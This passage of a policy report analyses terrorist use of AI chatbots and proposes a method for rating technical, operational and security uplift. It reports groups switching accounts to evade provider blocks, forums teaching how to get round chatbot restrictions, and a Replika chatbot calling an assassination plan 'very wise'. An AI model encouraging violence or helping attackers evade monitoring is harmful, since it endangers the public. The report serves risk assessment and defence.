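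Former members also described precautions the group took against the risks of using commercial chatbots. The trainers' laptops came with VPNs and encryption software. HSToday reports that users switched accounts if a provider blocked one or if it "became risky to use". The second reason suggests that the group thought using an account could endanger its members.

The restricted access is harder to interpret. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) attributes it to leaders' wish to keep oversight. The restriction may also have reduced the chance of a careless fighter revealing something to an AI company. But Shapiro's work on control inside terrorist groups would suggest that leaders might restrict a valuable tool even without that risk.

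Whatever the reason, the precautions had drawbacks. Fighters had to wait for someone else to ask their questions, and the group had to pay for subscriptions and assign skilled people to the AI unit. Foreign trainers had to travel to its camps, where Nigerian forces might have found them. Because the group's questions went through a few accounts, a provider that recognised one of them could also have learned a lot about the group's plans.

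BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes a guide to AI tools and their dangers that one of the Islamic State's main media arms published in English and Arabic in April 2025. The guide expressed deep concern about privacy and the data that AI services collect. Islamic State-linked operatives were training Boko Haram commanders to use AI in the same period, so the wider network seems to have considered AI useful enough to justify the risk, at least with precautions.

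AI use can also help attackers avoid attention. GNET points out that when a weapon requires dual-use equipment, the laboratory and factory work leaves signs that the authorities know how to look for. A chatbot lets an attacker do the early learning without consulting specialists, although he still has to do the physical work later. Juelich reports that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, relied on Claude Code rather than an engineer for the code that guides one of their rockets. This meant one fewer person who could inform on them, but it left a record of the work with Anthropic.

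The interviews don't show whether using AI made Boko Haram more or less secure overall. To estimate that, an assessor would need to know how many accounts the companies blocked, whether they recognised the users as terrorists, and whether any of the information reached the Nigerian authorities. The effect would probably also differ for a lone plotter in a city, whom police can arrest at home if a company reports him. Police can't easily make arrests in an armed camp, but a military that learned the camp's location could attack it, so the group still had reason to hide.

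### How reliable the interviews are

Premium Times found that the study contains no platform records or forensic evidence linking the group to the AI systems. Juelich acknowledges she could not corroborate several claims, because Boko Haram is secretive and its active members are hard to reach.

Former members were describing events from up to about three years earlier. They may have forgotten which advice came from AI, or credited AI with ideas the group later found useful. Some may have exaggerated to interest a researcher, or played down their own part by emphasising what foreigners and chatbots had taught them. One said, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," while others said the tools sometimes refused. Both could be true if the group eventually got its answers from another chatbot, but the first statement also sounds like an enthusiastic exaggeration.

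The main account deserves to be taken seriously. Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her some opportunity to check details. Members of two rival factions, who said they had learned from different contacts, described similar AI units. Other reports lend some support. Dnews reports that Tech Against Terrorism's researchers infiltrated an online forum where Islamic State supporters taught each other to use AI and get round its restrictions. A former American official told the New York Times that AI was helping some insurgents design drone parts and munitions fittings. He spoke anonymously about internal assessments, so outsiders can't check his claim. Together, this evidence makes it likely that the group used AI in its operations, but shows little about how much AI helped.

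Uplift is even harder to measure because AI arrived together with human trainers. HSToday reports Juelich's finding that knowledge of AI seems to spread by the same routes that have long carried weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. If Boko Haram's attacks improved after 2023, the trainers could have caused the improvement directly. An assessor should also compare a chatbot's operational advice with that of experienced advisers like these trainers. To separate the two effects, a researcher could look for units that received AI without other training, or training without AI, and compare their attacks.

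### What the companies replied

Anthropic told the New York Times that it built its products to refuse dangerous requests, including those about attack planning. OpenAI said that using its products for terrorism broke its rules and that it would keep strengthening its defences. Meta objected that the research concerned older models. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply.

Google spokesperson Karl Ryan disputed the substance, saying that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Specificity matters a great deal for technical help, since vague instructions for a weapon are unlikely to work, but it is a less reliable test of operational help. For example, "Consider sending fewer people" is neither specific nor detailed, but it could change an attack if the commander had not thought of it.

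Meta's objection is fair about safeguards, because Juelich did not test whether the group's methods would work on current models. Companies say their protections have improved since 2024, although many harmful requests still get through in recent benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened over the past year, but it did not test whether models refuse harmful requests.

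The interviews may also understate the present risk because they concern older models. Models have become far more capable since 2024, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards can now get better help. Juelich cites research on conventional weapons and intelligence for targeting by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. The research found that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how an organised group adopts AI than of how much help it could get from a current model.

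### Cases involving individuals

Some counterterrorism analysts told the New York Times that AI had so far played a larger role in plots by individuals than in attacks by established groups. Broekaert and Webber describe a notable rise during 2025 in cases where terrorists and violent extremists used AI to plan attacks (republished in Small Wars Journal, 2025). A 2026 review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) covers 12 incidents involving 15 people, including six completed attacks.

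The individual cases below involve different kinds of help.

| Case | Reported help | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and on evading the police | Technical and security |
| Stabbing at a Finnish school, May 2025 | Refining a plan and a manifesto | Operational, plus propaganda |
| Suspected Islamic State supporters in the United States and Western Europe | Questions about targets and means of attack | Operational and technical |
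| Plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II, 2021 | Approval and reassurance | Encouragement |
| Mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | "Information, guidance, and assistance", according to a lawsuit | Unclear |

The Finnish attacker most resembles the imagined plotter who already has a simple weapon. ASIS International reports that the 16-year-old spent months using a chatbot to refine his plan before he stabbed three classmates. This also fits Hadley's argument that small corrections can accumulate over a long conversation. But the case doesn't show that the plan improved, or that the boy would have given up without the chatbot.

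In the Las Vegas case, the logs show that the attacker asked for technical and security help, but not how much the answers changed what he did. The suspected Islamic State supporters also asked for more than one kind of help. Aaron Zelin, a terrorism researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told the New York Times that none of their inquiries had led to a successful plot.

In the plot against the Queen, a chatbot gave the attacker encouragement, which doesn't fit any of the three kinds of help. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, before the release of ChatGPT, and later found his conversations with "Sarai", a chatbot he had created with the app Replika. According to ICCT, Chail told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, and it called this "very wise". When he asked whether he could do it, the chatbot assured him that he could. Such encouragement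 could increase the number of attempts (N) or make an attacker more likely to continue, even if he learns nothing about weapons, planning or secrecy. It doesn't require a very capable model.

Comparisons between reviews of these cases are useful only if the reviews define the cases in the same way. The Combating Terrorism Center notes that a British court convicted Chail of treason rather than terrorism, so a search limited to terrorism convictions would miss him. A review that also includes school attacks will find more cases than one that requires a political motive.

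### When chat records become evidence

Investigators can learn from chat records what an attacker wanted, when he began planning and what he already knew. The records can help prove intent and may lead to accomplices. But records that investigators read only after an attack didn't help stop it, so they don't lower s for that attack.

The Las Vegas logs, for example, helped explain part of an attack that had already happened, and the driver could not be tried because he had died. The prospect of leaving a record may deter someone who hopes to escape, but probably matters less to someone who expects to die. Evidence found after an attack can still prevent later ones if police use it to find other people planning them.

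In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuit, the family of a badly wounded child alleges that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the 18-year-old attacker's long-range planning before the attack. If a court finds this to be true, the case would show that a company can detect a dangerous user without anyone stopping the attack in time.

An assessor should therefore divide the provider's effect on s into steps. Suppose a company notices half of the users who are planning an attack and reports a fifth of those to the police, who act in time on half of the reports. The chance that monitoring stops an attacker is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. Reporting every user it noticed would raise this to 25%, if the police still acted in time on half of the reports. They might not, because the company would also report more people who were never going to attack anyone.

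Long conversations give a provider more time to notice a plot. A boy who discusses a plot for months may reveal much more than someone who asks two questions about a location. For each case, investigators could publish when the user first expressed a violent intention, when the provider first flagged the account, and whether the provider told anyone. Assessors could use this information to estimate how much warning monitoring gives and how often anyone acts on it.

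### What the cases cannot show

The share of known attackers who succeeded may be a poor measure of AI's effect. In the ICCT's review, six of 12 incidents (50%) were completed attacks. According to Europol figures in World Border Security Congress' *When violence shapes identities in a larger pool of perpetrators*, the EU had 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, counting foiled and failed attempts, of which attackers completed 22 (49%). The similarity between these rates might suggest that AI makes no difference.

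But the two sets of cases were not chosen in the same way, and 12 incidents are too few for a useful comparison. Even if they were a random sample of plots involving AI, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate would run from about 21% to 79%. The sample probably isn't random, because investigators may search an attacker's devices more thoroughly after a completed attack, which would make completed attacks too common in it. Plots discovered because of a chat record would have the opposite effect, making completed attacks too rare.

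A rising number of cases is also hard to interpret. Suppose that 100 plots become public every year and the share of plotters who use a chatbot in their planning rises from 5% to 20%, only because chatbot use has grown in general. The number of AI-related cases would rise from 5 to 20 even if chatbots made no attack more likely to succeed. This could explain part of the increase that Broekaert and Webber describe.

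People whom the police never identify do not appear in court records or interviews at all. If AI helps some plotters stay hidden, greater uplift in security could lead to fewer known cases. This problem is smaller for completed attacks in public places, where the police usually identify the attacker, than for people who are still preparing, who gave up unnoticed, or who secretly helped an attacker. Investigators may also identify someone without learning that he used AI, especially if he ran a model on his own computer and deleted the records.

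Cases also don't show what the same people would have done without AI. Investigators could partly answer this from seized devices, many of which contain a search history as well as chat logs. They could check whether an attacker had already found the information before he asked a chatbot, whether he searched for it again afterwards, and whether he changed his plan. If a detail appeared in his searches first, the chatbot probably added little. If he had searched for it repeatedly without success and changed his plan soon after the chatbot answered, the evidence of uplift would be much stronger.

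## How to rate and report each kind of help separately

An assessor may have a laboratory trial, expert scores for written plans, a record of refusals and a few criminal cases, each of which is evidence about a different kind of help. A single label such as "high risk" hides these differences. The following procedure keeps them visible until the last step:

1. State the threat model and describe the attacker.
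2. Identify the bottleneck, where this attacker would most probably fail without AI.
3. Choose a baseline for each kind of help.
4. Rate technical help, operational guidance and the net security effect separately, giving the evidence for each rating and the confidence in it.
5. Combine the ratings, and check that no effect appears twice.

### Describing the attacker

A threat model starts with the attacker because the same test result can be alarming or irrelevant depending on who the attacker is. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the model also state what skills, tools and resources the attack requires, and that developers update it as attackers change their methods.

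Zhang's taxonomy, which appeared online in August 2026, would standardise how attackers are described. It divides each of six attributes into four or five tiers, for a total of 29 tiers. Organisational capacity, for example, runs from a single person or small cluster to an institution with at least a hundred members. An attacker's profile gives one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

One of Zhang's two sample profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has little money and can use a university laboratory. This researcher resembles the trained chemist whom developers' thresholds overlook. Because the researcher already has most of the scientific knowledge, Zhang suggests testing whether AI helps with planning and logistics, and recruiting participants with expertise instead of novices. For organised groups, which Juelich also wants developers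 to test against, Zhang suggests several sessions in which participants divide the work.

Zhang says the researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, but places him in the second tier of AI skill, which is for people who run models themselves. This looks like a slip. It would hardly affect a test of scientific help, but it matters for attacker security because a company can't see what he asks a model he runs himself. An assessor should therefore record the kind of access separately, along with intent and skill at staying hidden.

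Records of past attacks can keep an attacker profile realistic. In the 272 American terrorism cases Zhang used to study planning time, plotters prepared for 20 days or less in a quarter of cases, 95 days or less in half, and more than 285 days in another quarter. An assessor who gives an attacker eight months is describing someone slower than most, which may be right if the attacker has to build an unfamiliar weapon. Budgets are usually small too. Of 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money.

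Zhang wants developers to commit to an attacker profile before they test the model, much as medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. Otherwise a developer could see the results and then choose the attacker who makes the model look safest. Outside auditors would check that the tests matched the profile, and a public registry would list both. Zhang judged the taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification, but did not ask several assessors to classify the same attacker, so nobody knows how often they would agree.

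### Finding the bottleneck

In the risk formula, c is the chance that the weapon works, e is the chance that the attacker then carries out the attack, and s is the chance that nobody stops him first. The smallest of the three is the bottleneck, because it has the most room to rise. If c is 0.10, e is 0.30 and s is 0.20, a weapon certain to work would multiply the attacker's chance of success by 10, perfect execution by 3.3, and perfect secrecy by 5. These upper limits on the effect of each kind of help show where to test most carefully, but not whether AI can provide the help.

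The Frontier Model Forum recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model performs the difficult steps of a cyberattack significantly better than other available resources. Its list of steps includes attack planning as well as finding unknown software flaws, writing malware, gaining more access inside a system and running a whole attack. The list has no separate entry for avoiding discovery, so an assessor who uses it should add one.

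### Choosing three baselines

The technical and operational baselines depend on whether the attacker already has skilled colleagues or an experienced organiser. For security, the baseline should be the same attacker working without AI, who might need accomplices but would not create a chat record.

Measured uplift can depend heavily on what the attacker would use without AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes a phishing study by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was 12% for ordinary phishing messages, and about the same as the AI system's for messages by human experts. As a ratio of click rates, uplift is therefore 4.5 for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary messages, and about 1 for a gang with an expert writer. The gang might still save labour, which could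 lead it to attack more people.

The same paper warns against comparing each new model only with earlier AI. Five releases that each improved an attacker's chances by 20% would together multiply them by about 2.5, although no single comparison would look serious. An assessor can avoid this problem by measuring the new model against both tools without AI and the AI systems already available, and reporting the two results separately. Comparing the results shows how much of the risk the new release adds.

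### Rating size and confidence

Vaccaro and colleagues, whose proposed standards for measuring harmful uplift date from early 2026, want developers to publish uplift ratios with confidence intervals, along with the scores behind them. An assessor can use the same format for each kind of help. *Toward Risk Thresholds* criticises ratings of high, medium and low because they depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to show small changes. Labels are still convenient for readers, so the assessor should define them in numbers before seeing the results. For example:

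| Chance with AI divided by chance without it | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Lowers |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | Little change |
| Above 1.1 and below 2 | Moderate |
| 2 or more | Large |

Confidence needs its own rating, because a large effect that was guessed calls for a different response from one that was measured. A reasonable rule is to give high confidence only to controlled comparisons whose participants resemble the attacker, medium confidence to comparisons that need an extra step of judgement, such as turning a plan's score into a chance of success, and low confidence to estimates based mostly on judgement.

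A single small trial should rarely be given a high confidence rating, even when its result is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate published trials, including two in which Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a statistically significant uplift of 2.1, but a later card reported an uplift of 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was not significant. Both figures appear to be for the same model. If so, its uplift would have been rated "large" based on the first trial alone and only "moderate" based on the second.

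Security has the least evidence, but there is a precedent for scoring it. The same table lists accuracy, detail, detection and success as the criteria for a Meta trial of chemical and biological attack plans. The trial found no significant effect, and Meta released no data from it. A detection score for a written plan would also leave out the attacker's exposure from using the model.

Harmless substitute tasks can mislead assessors about attacker security. Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing a substitute with the real task on 18 characteristics, including detectability. In their example with hypothetical scores, the substitute gets 0.9 for detectability and the real task 0.3. No characteristic differs more, yet the overall similarity is 0.78, and their formula gives the substitute an 88% chance of being valid. Such a task might measure scientific help well but attacker security badly,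 so an assessor should check detectability separately before using the task to rate security.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is available only as a chatbot on its developer's website. The threat model covers two attackers, each of whom has to build a weapon and can get past the chatbot's refusals. Without AI, a lone novice would need eight months to prepare, and a group with a trained technician and an experienced organiser would need six.

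In this invented example, the assessor has three sets of evidence. The first is a large randomised trial of a harmless construction task, in which AI raises the success rate from 10% to 25% among novices and from 60% to 63% among a smaller number of technicians. For the second, experts read attack plans and estimate how often each would succeed if the weapon worked and nobody intervened. With AI, their average estimate rises from 30% to 40% for novices but stays at 50% for experienced organisers.

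Finally, experienced investigators estimate how soon each attacker would be discovered, using a simulated plot and the developer's own tests of its monitoring. They put the novice's rate of discovery at 0.2 a month. With the chatbot he would finish in six months instead of eight, but the developer's monitoring would add 0.15 to his monthly rate. The group's rate without AI is 0.3, mostly because it has to approach outside specialists. With the chatbot it needs fewer specialists, so its rate falls to 0.2 and it finishes in five months. Monitoring adds only 0.02 because one careful member asks all the group's questions.

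The assessor can now calculate the net security effect by subtraction. The chance of staying undiscovered is exp(−λT), where λ is the monthly rate of discovery and T the number of months, so a lower λT means better security:

net security effect = (λT without AI − λT with AI but no monitoring) − λT added by monitoring

novice: (1.6 − 1.2) − 0.9 = −0.5

group: (1.8 − 1.0) − 0.1 = +0.7

A net effect of −0.5 multiplies the novice's chance of staying undiscovered by exp(−0.5), or 0.6. For the group, the multiplier is exp(0.7), or 2.0.

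| | Lone novice | Organised group |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck without AI | Building the weapon | Staying undiscovered |
| Technical baseline | Web search and manuals | Its own technician |
| Technical rating | 10% to 25% (×2.5): large | 60% to 63% (×1.05): little change |
| Technical confidence | High | Medium, because few technicians took part |
| Operational baseline | Web search and his own judgement | Its own organiser |
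| Operational rating | 30% to 40% (×1.3): moderate | 50% to 50% (×1.0): little change |
| Operational confidence | Medium | Medium |
| Security baseline | Working alone for eight months | Working with outside specialists for six months |
| Net security rating | 20% to 12% (×0.6): lowers | 17% to 33% (×2.0): large |
| Security confidence | Low | Low |
| Overall chance of success | 0.6% to 1.2% (×2.0) | 5.0% to 10.5% (×2.1) |

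The chatbot roughly doubles the chances of success for both the novice and the group, but in different ways. It helps the novice build and plan, although using it also makes him easier to catch. The group learns almost nothing from the chatbot but can use it to avoid contacts that might have exposed the plot. An assessor who tested only technical help would conclude that the chatbot was dangerous when used by novices and nearly harmless when used by the group.

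The two cases also need different safeguards. Blocking technical answers would remove most of the novice's gain, but it would help against the group only if it also stopped the chatbot from replacing outside specialists. The developer would therefore need to look at which tasks the group gives the chatbot.

Before multiplying the ratings, the assessor must check for double counting. Here both arms of the construction trial had the same time, so the months that AI saves appear only in the security rating. The experts who judged the plans assumed that nobody would intervene, so the risk of arrest also affects only the security rating. If the experts had marked plans down for being easy to discover, the assessor would have had to ask them to score the plans again.

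*Toward Risk Thresholds* recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see which matters most. In this example, the effect of monitoring has the weakest evidence behind it but changes the result a great deal. If monitoring added only 0.05 a month, the chatbot would multiply the novice's chance of success by 3.7. If it added 0.30, the multiplier would be 0.8, so the chatbot would reduce his chance of success. The overall figure of 2.0 is therefore much less certain than a reader would expect from the trial of technical help.

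For this reason the assessor should publish the separate ratings as well as the total. The assessor also needs to state the attacker's profile, the kind of access and whether safeguards were on. The overall figures in the table assume that the attacker gets the help he asks for, so they overstate the average risk if refusals often stop him.

### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights can't later withdraw the model or repair its safeguards, and the developer's monitoring adds nothing to λ for anyone who runs the model privately. If the developer in the example released the weights, the novice's net security effect would change from −0.5 to +0.4, even though the model's advice would be the same. His chance of staying undiscovered would rise to 30%, and his chance of success would rise from 1.2% to 3.0%.

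The group would gain much less, from 10.5% to 11.6%, because monitoring already posed little threat to it. An assessor who considered only sophisticated attackers might therefore conclude that monitoring makes little difference, even though it is the main obstacle for the novice.

These figures assume that the novice can run the model himself. Zhang classes this as an intermediate skill, above ordinary use of a chatbot. Someone without it might use a website that hosts the open-weight model, whose operator could monitor him. The assessor should therefore rate hosted and private use separately and estimate how many attackers would manage each. Software that makes models easier to install would move people from hosted to private use, even if the model itself didn't change.

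Running an open-weight model without a provider can also increase the other kinds of help, because users can remove the model's safety training or train it further for a harmful task. But Zhang cites estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so an attacker who wants privacy may have to accept a weaker assistant. That trade-off ends once open-weight models are good enough for his purpose.

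Because an open-weight release is permanent, the developer should rate the model as if no one monitored its use and its safety training had been removed. It should also consider future attackers, including people who will combine the model with better tools in a few years. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not said publicly which attackers they have in mind.

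Open-weight models also limit how much credit a closed model's developer can claim for its monitoring. Careful attackers may switch to an open-weight model they run privately, leaving the developer to catch mainly careless ones. If an open-weight model gives equally good help, the closed model adds no capability, and its monitoring protects the public only from people who keep using it.

### Measuring help without restricting it

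An assessor can rate operational help as moderate and still advise the developer not to restrict it. The rating measures how much the model helps an attacker, but a developer deciding whether to restrict that help also has to consider the effect on everyone else. Critics can reasonably argue that operational advice is too general to restrict, because wedding planners, charities and delivery firms all need help with schedules, places and logistics, and a model that refused them would be useless.

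A simple calculation shows why that may often be the right advice. Suppose one in a million users is planning an attack, and a filter flags 90% of these people and only 0.1% of everyone else. Among 10 million users, it would flag nine of the ten plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Blocking or reporting everyone it flagged would do a lot of harm for a small benefit, particularly if the plotters could get the same advice elsewhere.

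The Frontier Model Forum describes other options for developers, including training a model to give safe, partial answers to questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses, limiting who can use certain capabilities, and sharing information with people who defend against attacks. A developer could also allow ordinary planning questions and intervene only when a user combines them with a stated intention to hurt someone. To choose between these options, the developer has to know which kind of help matters to which attacker, and it can't learn that from a technical test alone.

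### Would every model cross the threshold?

Assessors can count small gains in planning and secrecy without classing every capable model as dangerous, provided the threshold requires an effect of a stated size rather than any help at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds* gives two examples from hacking. The AI company Magic asks whether its model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity, but OpenAI later dropped the figure for reasons that are unclear from the paper.

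If the threshold for operational guidance were a ratio of 2, the novice's 1.3 in the worked example would not cross it. But separate thresholds can miss combined effects. Ratios of 1.5 for each of the three kinds of help would stay below a threshold of 2, but together they would multiply the attacker's chance of success by 3.4. Developers therefore also need a threshold for the combined estimate. They could apply it only to threat models with severe harm, so that advice on minor crimes would not trigger it.

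*Toward Risk Thresholds* goes further and objects to strict cut-offs, under which a model counts as risky just above the line and safe just below it. It proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability of each level of risk. A developer might then report a 30% chance that a model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success, and decide in advance what probability would require new safeguards. The paper acknowledges that no statistical method can settle how much risk is intolerable, which is a question for society.

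The Forum leaves open how to compare a small gain for many novices with a large gain for one capable attacker. One way is to count expected attacks. In the worked example, the chatbot adds 5.5 successful attacks for every 100 groups that try and 0.6 for every 100 novices who try. If each success did the same harm, helping one group would add about as much expected harm as helping nine novices. The comparison would change if the groups caused more deaths per attack, or if the chatbot persuaded more novices to try.

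### What to publish

Security ratings that show which chatbot gives the best advice on secrecy, or which company's monitoring catches the fewest people, would help an attacker choose which chatbot to use. Technical ratings usually pose a smaller risk, because someone who learns that a model is good at chemistry still has to get past its safeguards, while someone who learns that a company rarely checks a certain kind of account can use that information immediately.

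Keeping everything secret would also be dangerous, because a developer could hide weak monitoring. As a compromise, the developer could publish the method, the attacker profiles, the baselines, the confidence ratings and perhaps a broad label for each kind of help. Detection rates, transcripts and the advice would go only to auditors or a government institute, which would say publicly whether they agreed with the labels. Zhang's registry would also leave out sensitive details.

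Even broad labels can reveal too much when there are only a few models to compare. The auditor could then publish security ratings for the industry as a whole, or wait to publish until the developer has fixed a weakness. Some publicity may help deter misuse, since people who believe a company will notice them may decide not to ask its model for help.

### Using judgement without trials

Many security ratings, and some operational ones, will rest on expert judgement for years. This is a serious weakness, but leaving a factor out doesn't avoid relying on judgement. An assessor who ignores security is in effect multiplying the risk by 1, which is also a judgement, with no stated evidence or range.

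*Toward Risk Thresholds* describes a way to combine judgement with data as they arrive. The assessor treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. Suppose investigators think that 30% of plotters with AI would stay undiscovered, and the assessor counts this opinion as 10 observations, three of them undiscovered. In a later simulation, 20 of 40 plotters stay undiscovered. The new estimate is:

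(3 + 20) / (10 + 40) = 46%

If the assessor had counted the same opinion as 40 observations, the result would be (12 + 20) / (40 + 40), or 40%. It therefore takes more evidence to change a confident expert's estimate, which is a fault if the confidence is misplaced. The method also treats a simulated plotter as equivalent to a real one. An assessor who doubts this could give each simulated case less weight.

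The paper suggests that experts check whether the resulting model's structure matches how attacks work and whether it leaves out an important variable. Assessors can also compare its results with other evidence, such as red-teaming, and check whether it would have predicted incidents that happened after they built it. This last check is the most convincing but also the slowest for rare attacks.

The weight a developer should give a weak estimate depends on the decision. A low-confidence warning about attacker security is enough to justify another test or an easily reversed change in monitoring, but it is a poor reason by itself to withdraw a useful product. The same warning deserves more weight before an open-weight release, because the developer can't recall the weights if better evidence appears later.
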